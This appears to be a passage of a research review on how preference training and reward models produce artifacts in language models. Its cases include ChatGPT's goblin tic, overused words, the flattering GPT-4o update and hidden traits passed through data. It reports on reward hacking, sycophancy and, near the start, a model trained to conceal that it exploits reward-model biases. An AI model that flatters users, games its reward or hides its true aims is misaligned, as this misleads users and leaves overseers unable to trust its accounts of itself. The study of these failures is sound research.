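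Finally, the researchers trained the model to conceal its aim. Before this, an automated questioner could often get the model to explain that it was following the biases of reward models, but afterwards it almost never did. A model's account of why it mentions chocolate may therefore be unreliable, particularly if its training has penalised the true explanation.

The experiment shows that a model can form a general concept of what raters reward and act on it. It doesn't show how often preference training produces such a concept by accident, because developers of ordinary assistants don't give them documents about invented biases and then reward them for satisfying as many as possible. Ordinary training does partly resemble the experiment, since language models learn from text that includes published research on reward models' real biases, such as giving longer answers higher scores, and preference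 training rewards some of those biases.

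## Reports from deployed assistants: how rewarded wording spreads

The developer of a released assistant usually notices an odd habit first and then has to find its cause, whereas researchers who plant an artifact already know what it is and where they put it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such search in unusual detail. The search began when ChatGPT started to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors.

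### The goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI first saw the habit clearly in November 2025, after it released GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so staff were checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to count those too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI doesn't give the underlying rates. It didn't find the increases alarming at the time.

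Mentions rose further with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, when, according to Gizmodo, some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation". A second investigation found that many of the mentions came from users who had selected "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Selecting it added a system prompt, a standing instruction that the model reads before the conversation, which asked for a playful, nerdy mentor. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. Per response, goblins were therefore about 78 times as common with this personality as without it:

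$$\frac{0.667/0.025}{0.333/0.975}\approx 78$$

The prompt explains part of this, since a playful mentor might occasionally mention goblins. But mentions had also grown from one model to the next, which suggested that training was involved. OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare answers the model had written to the same task during reinforcement learning, with and without creature words. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, it tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than those without.

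Comparing answers to the same task rules out the task as the explanation. But the answers weren't edited to differ only in the word, so the reward may have favoured other playful touches in them rather than the word itself. OpenAI also doesn't explain how it built the reward. If the reward came from people's choices, the goblins may have been a dataset artifact. If a language model scored answers against a description of the personality, the bias towards goblins may have come from that model.

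### Why the habit appeared without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. But a network uses the same weights for every prompt, so a change that makes "goblin" more likely in one conversation can make it more likely in others. The formula for the best policy leaves out this effect. It has a separate solution for each prompt, so under the formula, the reward would have left all other conversations unchanged.

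OpenAI tracked mentions of goblins during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy prompt. As a made-up example, the rate might rise from 2% to 20% with the prompt and from 0.03% to 0.3% without it. Goblins would become ten times as common in both cases but remain far more common with the prompt. The parallel rise is good evidence that the habit spread from the Nerdy training, although something else in the same training run could have raised both rates. Repeating the run without the Nerdy reward would have been a stronger test.

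Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied the same question in small open models. They trained each model to mention goblins under a single system prompt and then tested it under others. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", the habit spread widely. Llama-3.1-8B mentioned goblins in 60.1% of answers under that prompt and in 50.5% under the others. The habit spread less when the training prompt was more distinctive. With the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt as the training prompt, the goblin rate was 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under others.

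This seems to conflict with what OpenAI saw, but a second experiment suggests a possible explanation. Zhao and colleagues first trained a model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then continued that training under a particular system prompt. The table gives averages over three such prompts.

| Goblin training | Goblin rate under the chosen prompt | Goblin rate under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
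| With no system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Under the chosen prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under the chosen prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Once the model had the habit in ordinary conversation, further training under one prompt strengthened it under every prompt. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model has a default character that influences its behavior in every context, and that a habit spreads when training changes this character. Anthropic similarly thinks that training after the initial stage mostly refines a single "Assistant" character. If ChatGPT already mentioned goblins occasionally before the Nerdy training, its case would resemble the last row of the table. However, Zhao and colleagues' goblin models learned by imitating examples, whereas OpenAI's learned from rewards and were probably much larger.

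The same researchers limited the habit's spread to other prompts. While training the model under the helpful-assistant prompt, they penalized it for changing how it answered when there was no system prompt. Llama's goblin rate under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly to 64.0%.

### How a rewarded word becomes training data

Mentions of goblins spread not only between prompts within one model but also from one model to the next. OpenAI describes this as a feedback loop. Developers reward a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers contain an unusual word, so the model uses that word more often. Developers then use some of the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers, and the model trained on them uses the word even more readily.

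Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model mentions goblins in 0.1% of its answers and that each round of reinforcement learning multiplies the odds of a mention by five. If each new model learns to imitate a representative sample of the previous model's answers and then goes through the same reinforcement learning, the rate rises from 0.1% to 0.5%, then 2.4%, then 11%. The reward causes all of this growth, because imitation only preserves the current rate. If developers then drop the reward but keep the examples, the next model will still start at 11%. If they keep only the highest-scoring answers as examples, that selection raises the rate further.

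GPT-5.5 inherited the habit in roughly this way. Its training began before OpenAI had found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". OpenAI also found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become verbal tics, whereas most uses of "frog" were legitimate. ChatGPT never offered the Nerdy personality with GPT-5.5, but the model still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had.

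OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, and GPT-5.4's creature mentions fell. It also removed the reward that favoured goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. These last two changes came too late for GPT-5.5, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that suppresses the habit without removing it from the model. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mentions of goblins, pigeons and all other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant".

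Filtering the data is a more lasting remedy, but it works only for words that someone has identified. Language models can also pass on traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits, and a reward for playfulness could favour some other word after mentions of goblins are removed.

### "Delve" and the people who rate answers

OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had the reward and the training data. Outside researchers studying other overused words have to rely mostly on what the models write. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identifies 21 words, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", that became much more common in biomedical abstracts between 2020 and 2024 for no obvious reason and that ChatGPT-3.5 also used more than human authors did. "Delves" appeared 183 times per million words in ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts and 0.3 times in the published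 ones. A later model, GPT-4o-mini, used "delves" only 23 times per million words but "underscores" 1,049 times, up from 60.

Most of these words were much rarer in other scientific abstracts, news and Wikipedia, so the model probably wasn't just reproducing the frequencies in its original training text. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested the effect of later training by having the base version of Llama 3.2 and a version with instruction and preference training continue about 9,850 half-abstracts. "Underscore" appeared 4 times per million words in the base model's text and 125 times in the other's, and "nuanced" went from 0.6 to 51. Of 32 words that researchers had already identified as overused, 28 were more common after the extra training.

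This is good evidence that the overuse develops after the initial training, but the comparison can't separate the effect of preferences from that of the example answers used in instruction training. Juzek and Ward considered preferences the more plausible cause because nothing was known to link instruction training to overused words. The goblins in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data give some reason to suspect such a link.

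Juzek and Ward also tested people's preferences directly. In their first study, participants in India chose between abstracts with and without the overused words, and showed no clear preference across 607 ratings. When the abstract with the words began with "delve", people tended to choose the other one, possibly because they associated the word with AI. For the second study, Juzek and Ward removed the best-known AI words and made 30 pairs of abstracts of about equal length. In each pair, one abstract had many of the words that Llama had come to overuse and the other had few. They recruited participants from Africa and Southeast Asia, since companies often hire annotators in the Global South. These participants chose the version with more of the words in 52.4% of 4,039 ratings.

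Juzek and Ward treat this 52.4% as a clear preference, but their test assumes independent ratings, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 49% to 56% and includes 50%, which would mean no preference.

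Even a slight preference could matter in training. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% win rate means a score gap of ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.10. At the optimum, that gap multiplies the odds of the wordier style by 2.6 if β is 0.1 and by about 120 if β is 0.02. But this account doesn't fit "nuanced", the word that increased most. In pairs where it appeared in the version with more overused words, people chose that version only 46.6% of the time.

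Another hypothesis is that words like "delve" are more common in the English that many annotators speak, for instance in Nigeria. Juzek and Ward checked a collection of regional Englishes and found no variety in which the overused words were especially frequent. This is only weak evidence against the hypothesis, because the collection has about a million words for most varieties, and "delve" appears only about twice per million words even in news text. The second rating study doesn't test the hypothesis, because it had no comparison group from North America or Europe.

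Age could also explain a preference for these words. Annotators tend to be young, and almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Or annotators who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality, whatever dialect they speak. Neither study's results are enough to distinguish these explanations.

The evidence is similar for the "not X but Y" construction that many assistants overuse. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) says human feedback is probably the decisive cause but acknowledges that this is an inference. It compared assistants' text with human writing and didn't include base models.

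People may also carry overused words back into the data. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) analyzed 737,083 hours of podcast conversation and found that the use of words such as "delve" and "meticulous" in unscripted speech rose abruptly after ChatGPT's release. In an experiment with 496 people, participants started using a chatbot's words after a brief chat with it. Some people who pick up these words will write text that later models train on or rate those models' answers. It isn't clear that they would rate the words more highly, though, since the participants in India seemed to dislike "delve".

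### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

The next case is more about what an assistant approves of than which words it uses. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI started to withdraw it four days later. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The programmer Simon Willison found this "relatively thin". Willison (2025) was much happier with the longer account that followed, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), and compared it to a good report on a service outage.

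OpenAI says it trains models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. As an invented example, suppose the main signal takes 0.3 points off a flattering answer and the thumbs signal adds 0.5. If the weights are 80% and 20%, a flattering answer loses 0.14 points overall. At 60% and 40%, it gains 0.02, so training starts to encourage flattery.

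OpenAI calls this an early assessment. It also mentions changes to memory and to how recent the model's data were, and says each change had looked beneficial by itself. It doesn't give the weights or the results of retraining without the thumbs signal. The thumbs data therefore probably contributed, but OpenAI hasn't shown how much.

Before release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI trusted the users' response and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

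Those users' reaction suggests that the thumbs data recorded a real preference. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in *Science* that found something similar. In experiments with 2,405 people, advice that took the user's side left participants more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. They still preferred the assistants that gave such advice and trusted them more.

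It is less certain that people would still prefer the flattering answer if they knew that flattery was the only difference between the two. Many people value praise for a business plan because they take it as an honest judgement, and they would probably value it less if they knew that the assistant praised every plan. That part of the preference is close to an artifact, because the user takes the praise as evidence that the plan is good. Other people may want encouragement whether or not it is deserved. Their preference is real, though it may be short-sighted. I expect the data to contain both kinds of preference, and a thumbs-up doesn't distinguish them.

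OpenAI's case against the update doesn't depend on that distinction, because the company had decided that its models shouldn't be sycophantic even if users like it. In its first account, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when people later regret the advice, but the participants in the *Science* study trusted the validating assistants more, so some of the harm might never show up as dissatisfaction.

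### Other developers' reports and what outsiders can check

Wu and colleagues reviewed what eight developers had disclosed up to 1 October 2026, and described no report from another company that traces a habit of wording to a reward. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it acknowledged complaints about jargon and opaque phrasing and said that the new model puts its main point earlier. It also published automated test results in which sycophancy averaged 1.60 on a scale from 1 to 10, down from 1.77 for Opus 5, but these results don't explain where the behaviour came from. Xiaomi investigated why its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model repeated itself, but the repetition was in the model's calls to software tools, not in its prose. Google's documentation for its current models covers tone only in refusals.

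A developer can compare the scores of individual training answers, search the fine-tuning data and count words in real conversations. OpenAI used these methods to connect the goblins to one reward among many, which nobody could have done from ChatGPT's answers alone. But outsiders can't repeat the analysis without the reward model and the data. They also can't tell how many datasets the 76.2% refers to, how large the score differences were, or whether other rewards had smaller effects in the same direction. Developers also choose which investigations to publish, and it is easier to publish one about a harmless, funny habit than one about an embarrassing habit.

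Outsiders can measure what the models write. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that leading models overuse rare word sequences and verbs made from nouns, with notable differences between models. Such counts can test a developer's claim that a habit has faded, as long as the model stays the same while researchers collect its answers. But a developer can change a model without renaming it. Three days after launching MiMo-V2.6-Pro, Xiaomi replaced it with a version that repeats itself less and kept the same name. Users could check one part of the goblin story, because Codex kept the instruction about goblins in a file on their computers.

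## Methods that search for artifacts nobody has named

Most of the tests described so far require someone to suspect a particular artifact first. Someone has to think of lists before planting a preference for them, and OpenAI compared training answers with and without "goblin" only after people had noticed the word. Partial-input tests and the dataset audit by Movva and colleagues don't have this requirement, but they examine the data rather than the finished reward model. Several newer methods identify possible artifacts automatically. Some need only a reward model's scores, while others need its weights or its training data.

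### Proposing features and testing them

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, define a bias as a disagreement between a reward model and an LLM judge. For any feature *A*, edited pairs give two numbers:

$$R(A)=\text{average of } r(x,y_{\text{with }A})-r(x,y_{\text{without }A}),\qquad J(A)=\text{share of pairs in which the judge prefers } y_{\text{with }A}$$

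The feature counts as a bias if *R* is above zero and *J* is below one half. The judge was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The search runs separately on 20 topics, such as how-to guides and requests to affirm a conspiracy theory, because a reward model may like a feature only in some contexts. When the researchers first tried their measure on known features, the reward model favoured bold type on a broad mix of prompts, but on how-to questions it favoured lists as well. For each topic, the search has five steps:

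1. Six open language models answer a set of prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. Another language model reads several answers to the same prompt with their scores and proposes features. The researchers turn the scores upside down and ask what the low-scoring answers have in common, which encourages it to look for faults. They don't mention reward models, since it might then just list the biases it knows from published research.
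3. After merging near-duplicates, the search keeps 64 features.
4. A rewriting model adds each feature to some of the answers, and the reward model and judge compare the versions. The search drops the features that do worst on either measure and keeps those with the best combinations of high *R* and low *J*.
5. A language model writes four variations on each surviving feature, and the search measures them in the same way. After five rounds of measurement, ten features remain.

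The researchers then tested the remaining features on new prompts, using models from three companies to do the rewriting. They also removed duplicates and features that people wouldn't mind.

They applied the search to Skywork-V2-8B, which then ranked first on RewardBench 2, and found 17 candidates from 7 of the 20 topics. On a final test set, 10 of the candidates were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The candidates included ending a programming answer with "Hope this helps!", claiming to learn continuously from conversations, putting triple spaces between words in answers about politics, and inventing a quotation from a named official in answers about events that never happened.

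Wang and colleagues recognised that the quotations found by the search were a special case of a more serious problem, so they wrote a broader feature themselves and tested it. The feature was false but plausible details about the made-up event. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 on average, a lead that means a 93% chance of being chosen under the Bradley–Terry model, but the judge preferred the version with them in only 15.6% of pairs.

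The edits are a weak point. Few of the original answers had the feature being tested, so to save money the researchers compared each rewrite with the original instead of rewriting twice. Using three rewriters only partly makes up for this. Also, in several published examples, the original is a bare refusal, such as "I can't help with this", and the rewriter adds a sentence to it. A reward model might prefer almost any added content to a bare refusal.

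### From a typo to triple spaces

Nobody proposed triple spaces at the start. One of the sampled answers about politics contained a typo, so the language model suggested typing errors as a feature, and later variations moved away from that idea.

| Step | Feature | Effect on the score | How often the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0% |
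| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

The first two features lowered the score, so a search that kept only features that raised it would have dropped them and never reached the spaces. This search discards only the worst-scoring share in each round, and the judge strongly disfavored both features, which helped keep them in.

Repeated variation seems to help in general. With 320 features to test in every case, five rounds of variation found more and stronger biases than three, and three did better than one. But Wang and colleagues ran each version only once.

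The preference for extra spaces also appeared on most other conversational topics. The researchers acknowledge that some of the biases they found may be too far from normal text for a policy to learn, so this one may never matter in practice. Invented details are a greater worry, because language models already produce them.

### Recall on planted biases

To estimate what the search misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases towards section headings, lists, and openings such as "Sure". They used the same reward model as both the reward model and the judge. For answers with the planted feature, they added a bonus to the reward model's score and subtracted the same amount from the judge's score. They also added random noise to the scores.

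The first step of the search could still propose the planted feature when the noise was much larger than the bonus. The feature's frequency mattered more, and the search proposed it most reliably when the sample had a good share of answers both with and without it. A feature that appears in none of the samples can only be proposed later, as a variation on another feature.

These results probably overstate how well the search would find a less familiar artifact. All three features are well known, so a language model might suggest them regardless of the scores. The test also covers only the first step, with ten runs per condition.

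### Training a model to explain scores

Wang and colleagues have to run a new search for every topic. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a language model to explain the score difference between any two answers. The model reads both answers, with the higher-scoring one marked, and names features that might account for the difference. To test an explanation, another model adds the feature to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passes if the lower score rises and the higher one falls. The researchers then used direct preference optimization to make the explainer more likely to produce explanations that pass.

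For one reward model, this training raised the share of explanations that passed both tests from 32.3% to 48.4%, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o. Across three reward models and three versions of the explainer, 38% to 48% of explanations passed after training.

From 50 pairs scored by the reward model RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspicious features. They illustrate these by editing the sentence "You can expect around 70% accuracy". Changing "can" to "should" makes it more assertive, and repeating the user's own figures makes it look more thorough. A third edit adds a confidence level of 80–90% that has no basis in the question. Fein and colleagues had found that reward models penalise "I'm not entirely sure", so a caveat may gain or lose reward depending on how precise it looks.

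He and colleagues then added the six features to losing answers and retrained the reward model on the results. Its accuracy on RewardHackBench, a test of resistance to reward hacking, rose from 70.2% to 78.7%. Training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2%, so about 70% of the gain didn't require the discovered features.

The method is also less open-ended than it appears. The explainer first learned from explanations written by GPT-4o, and the training data included pairs that other researchers had built around known biases. This may be why several of the six features, such as padding and assertive wording, are familiar.

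### When the judge shares the artifact

Wang and colleagues' search can report only features on which the reward model and the judge disagree. If both favor a feature, *J* is above one half and the search drops it. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that LLM judges chose sycophantic answers much more often than people did. With such a judge, the search would miss a reward model's bias towards sycophancy. Judges and reward models could plausibly share artifacts because developers often train them on similar preference data, or use one language model's choices to train another.

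A judge's own dislikes can also cause false alarms. One of the 17 candidate artifacts was advice to speak to a mental health professional, given to people distressed by a conspiracy theory. Many readers would consider that advice an improvement.

In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026) searched for the preferences of LLM judges. They collected the choices of GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on 27,734 pairs of answers that people had already judged, then analysed those choices with the sparse-autoencoder method that Movva and colleagues had used on human ones. All three models favoured answers that stressed concrete structures and measurable processes over flexibility and uncertainty, whereas people tended to prefer the opposite. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the judge in Wang and colleagues' search, favoured refusals of sensitive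 requests more than people did. GPT-5.1 chose answers from OpenAI's models 12 percentage points more often than people did.

On these general conversations, the judges' choices matched people's about 70% of the time. On Reddit posts asking for legal or academic advice, GPT-5.1's choices matched users' votes only about 30% of the time, which is worse than chance. For academic questions, users tended to like short, informal comments, while GPT-5.1 tended to pick long, formal ones. Reddit votes are a poor measure of good legal advice, so the judge wasn't necessarily wrong. But using users' votes as the reference instead of the judge's choices, or the reverse, would flip many of the results.

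The named features also leave out much of what determines a judge's choices. They predicted the three judges' choices with an AUC of 0.61 to 0.66. Features taken from a network trained to predict those choices reached 0.81 to 0.84, but Wedgwood and colleagues could name at most 6 of these 32 features.

Using judges from several developers would help against artifacts that the judges don't share. Wang and colleagues' manual check of the final candidates removes false alarms, but it can't recover a feature that was dropped because the judge preferred it. To find such features, people would have to check some of the features that the reward model scores highest, regardless of the judge's preference.

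### Looking inside the reward model

Searching a reward model's internal features requires access to its weights, but doesn't require a judge to propose possible artifacts. In *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, Riggs and Brinkmann (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on six layers of a 7-billion-parameter reward model that had learned from HH-RLHF, which gave them 32,000 features per layer. They estimated how much removing each feature would change the score, then removed the 300 features with the largest estimated effects one at a time to measure the actual change.

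Some of the features were superficial. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score, and so did admitting a mistake and telling the user "You're right". Web addresses and "I don't know" lowered the score. However, removing the features usually closed only part of the gap in score, so other parts of the model must have contributed.

A reader of the post then looked for the cause in the training data. In 940 pairs, "https://" appeared only in the losing answer, and in 199 it appeared only in the winning one, so answers with a link lost 83% of these comparisons. Answers with "I don't know" lost 58% of theirs, 230 against 165. Another reader asked whether reading high-scoring answers would have revealed the same patterns. Riggs and Brinkmann hadn't tested this.

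Later researchers built such features into the reward model. In *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) cut a language model off at its middle layer, attached a sparse autoencoder, and computed the score as a weighted sum of its features:

$$r(x,y)=\sum_i w_i z_i$$

Here *z*ᵢ is how strongly feature *i* is present, and *w*ᵢ is its weight in the score. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, there are 65,536 features, and at most 192 are active for any one answer. GPT-4o names the features from examples. A developer who finds an unwanted feature can lower its weight without changing the scores of answers that lack it.

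Someone still has to read the list of features and decide whether the model should reward each one, because the weights only show what it does reward. For example, one feature with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming. This may help the model score technical answers correctly, but it could also lead the model to favour technical language where nobody wants it.

*BiasReducer* (2026) edits existing reward models. It uses a similar encoder to find which attributes a model is sensitive to, such as length and confidence, and then changes only the final layer, which produces the score. Because attributes matter more in some datasets than in others, it selects the edits separately for each dataset. Averaged across five reward models, one version improved results on three benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. Wang and colleagues had also tried to find undesirable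 features with sparse autoencoders, but had less success than with their search.

### Traits that no reader can see

A person can recognise triple spaces or a web address once a method points them out, but some patterns in training data aren't visible to a reader. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported an effect they called *Subliminal Learning*. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a particular animal, such as the owl, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second copy of the original model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the teacher's favourite more often than it had before this training.

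The effect mostly disappears when the student and teacher come from different base models. In its summary of the research, Anthropic concludes that the numbers contain model-specific patterns, not meaning that any reader could extract. An LLM judge from another family would therefore have little chance of noticing those patterns. Cloud and colleagues warn that filtering bad behaviour out of training data may not stop a model from learning it.

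Similar effects can occur in ordinary preference data. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, took an existing dataset and a system prompt *s*, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish. They gave each preference pair the weight

$$\big[\ln p(y_w\mid x,s)-\ln p(y_l\mid x,s)\big]-\big[\ln p(y_w\mid x)-\ln p(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

Researchers weighted each preference pair by how much the instruction increased a teacher model's preference for the winning answer, then kept only the pairs with the highest weights. None of these pairs contained Spanish, but a student model trained on them answered in Spanish. Unlike the number sequences, the pairs also affected models from other families.

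Aden-Ali and colleagues explain this as many tiny correlations adding up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each pair pushes the student towards Spanish by 0.01 on average, with random variation of 1 in either direction. Over 100 pairs, the total push is 1 and the typical random variation is 10, which hides the push. Over 25,000 pairs, the push is 250, larger than the typical random variation of about 158. Reading individual pairs wouldn't reveal the trend, because each one is almost entirely noise.

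An LLM judge could pass on its own traits in a similar way. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) describes an experiment in which a judge with a preference for cats, lions or pandas chooses between number sequences written by a student model. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a judge's scores do transmit hidden traits.

Such a trait can sometimes be recovered. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) rely on the fact that the original model predicts the teacher's data best when given the teacher's own system prompt. They first replace the system prompt with a block of numbers and adjust it until the model predicts the data well. They then ask the model to put that block into words, sentence by sentence, and keep the wordings that help it predict the data best. On number sequences from teachers prompted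 to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 recovered prompts named the right animal, while seven methods that searched for the text directly never found it.

The method also worked on preference pairs that the researchers had selected with Aden-Ali and colleagues' weights to make a model sycophantic or malicious. For almost every student model, at least one of three attempts produced a prompt from which an auditing model could identify the trait. Prompts recovered from randomly chosen pairs almost never suggested either trait. But the recovered text can include made-up details, such as a remark about carbohydrates in a prompt about flattery, and a single prompt may describe only the strongest effect. Hu and colleagues also tested the method only on data built to contain a hidden trait.

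### Tracing a behaviour to its training examples

Developers who notice an unwanted behaviour can also trace it back to the training examples that caused it. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) does this for OLMo 2 7B, a model whose developers published its training data and intermediate versions. After direct preference optimization, the model started to comply with harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction. For example, it complied with a request for a false message about a competitor in no more than 50 words.

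The method compares two differences in the model's internal numbers, **a**, averaged over an answer:

$$\mathbf v_{\text{behaviour}}=\text{average of }\big[\mathbf a(\text{answer after training})-\mathbf a(\text{answer before})\big],\qquad \mathbf v_{\text{pair}}=\mathbf a(y_w)-\mathbf a(y_l)$$

A training pair is suspect if the difference between its two answers points in nearly the same direction as the change in behaviour. In the top-ranked pairs, the winning answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the losing one refused. The fault was easy to see once these pairs had been found. Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut the harmful behaviour by 63%. Swapping the winners and losers in those pairs instead cut it by 78%. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing the data from the worst four cut it by 84%. Once the direction was known, ranking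 the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for an LLM judge.

This version needs a known behaviour. Goodfire also tried comparing random test prompts with random training pairs and grouping the ones that matched. One group showed that compliance with harmful requests had increased, and others showed changes in formatting and longer greetings. Goodfire doesn't claim that the grouping alone would have revealed the role of the formatting instruction. *Concept Influence* (2026) gives some theoretical support for such methods by showing that they approximate a more exact calculation of each example's influence. It also shows that they run more than ten times faster.

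The same technique failed on a different behaviour. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3 7B, a later model in the same family. They challenged the model after it had answered factual questions correctly. It switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before direct preference optimization and 32% of the time afterwards. In about half of the preference data, Qwen3-32B had written every winning answer and Qwen3-0.6B every losing one. When the model was trained on that half alone, the rate was 35%, and when the winners and losers were swapped, it was 0.6%.

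Nothing in the data looked sycophantic. Only 11 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. When exactly one of two answers endorsed a user's false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time, so an ordinary audit would have suggested that the data discouraged sycophancy. Removing the 60,000 most suspect pairs made no difference to the model's sycophancy. About 75,000 randomly chosen pairs, less than 30% of the data, were enough to produce the full effect.

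Blank and colleagues attribute the effect to the difference between the two models that wrote the answers, since Qwen3-32B gives in to such challenges 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B. Across 15 pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in how often the student gave in. Larger models tend to be more sycophantic, though, so the ratio may partly reflect a difference in size or ability. When the data instead combined answers from many models and GPT-4.1 picked the winners, the increase was less than half as large.

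Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had similar trouble with training on example answers. They used several tracing methods to look for the examples that taught a small version of OLMo 3 to use bold type, present both sides of an issue or tell users that their feelings are valid. For most behaviours, removing the 10% of examples that each method ranked highest worked no better than removing 10% at random. Even deleting every bold marker from the training data didn't make bold answers less common. The exception was refusals, which filtering did reduce.

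Their methods did work in a test where they mixed harmful financial advice into harmless data. An LLM judge found 97% of the harmful examples, and removing the examples it flagged eliminated the resulting misbehaviour. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned the other habits in earlier training, as part of a general assistant character, and that almost any examples of an assistant's answers bring that character out. Training only on coding problems produced many of the same habits. Rosser and Lee used 1% of the usual data and adjusted only a small set of added weights, so full training might give different results.

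Their result for bold type seems to conflict with the experiment in which Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed a reward model's bias toward bold type by deleting formatted preference pairs. The results probably differ because the reward model had learned its bias from the labels on those pairs, whereas OLMo could already write in bold.

Reinforcement learning makes tracing even harder, because the model generates its own training examples and they change as it learns. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) examines the limits of tracing in this setting.

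The methods differ most in the access they need, and each has its own blind spots.

| Method | Access needed | What it finds | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial-input test | Labelled data | Evidence that a clue exists | What the clue is |
| Sparse autoencoder on answer pairs | Labelled data | Nameable features that predict choices | Causes, and features that are hard to name |
| Proposed features tested with edited pairs | Reward model's scores and a judge | Features the reward model likes and the judge dislikes | Artifacts the judge shares, and rare features |
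| Trained explainer | Reward model's scores | Features that change the scores of a given pair | Whether the preference is a mistake |
| Sparse autoencoder inside a reward model | Reward model's weights | Internal features that move the score | The part of the score that no named feature explains |
| Recovering a hidden prompt | Training data and a model's weights | The strongest hidden trait, in words | Weaker traits |
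| Tracing to training examples | Training data and the model before and after training | Examples that teach a particular behaviour | Behaviours spread thinly over the data or learned earlier |

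## Would a better learner see past the raters' errors?

More capable models might not learn to disregard artifacts, so developers may still need to hunt for them. A model that understood people well might work out that an annotator had chosen the longer answer out of haste, and learn what the annotator meant to reward. But it could also predict people's mistakes, which would help it fit the labels.

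### The argument from predictable errors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years about the dangers of AI, stated the pessimistic view in 2022 in a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Tyre and Wentworth (2023), in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, quote his entry on human raters and discuss it at length. The argument runs as follows:

1. Human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors".
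2. A model that predicts these errors fits the ratings better than a model that predicts only what people want.
3. Training favours the better fit.
4. A model trained on ratings therefore learns what raters reward, which differs from what people want.

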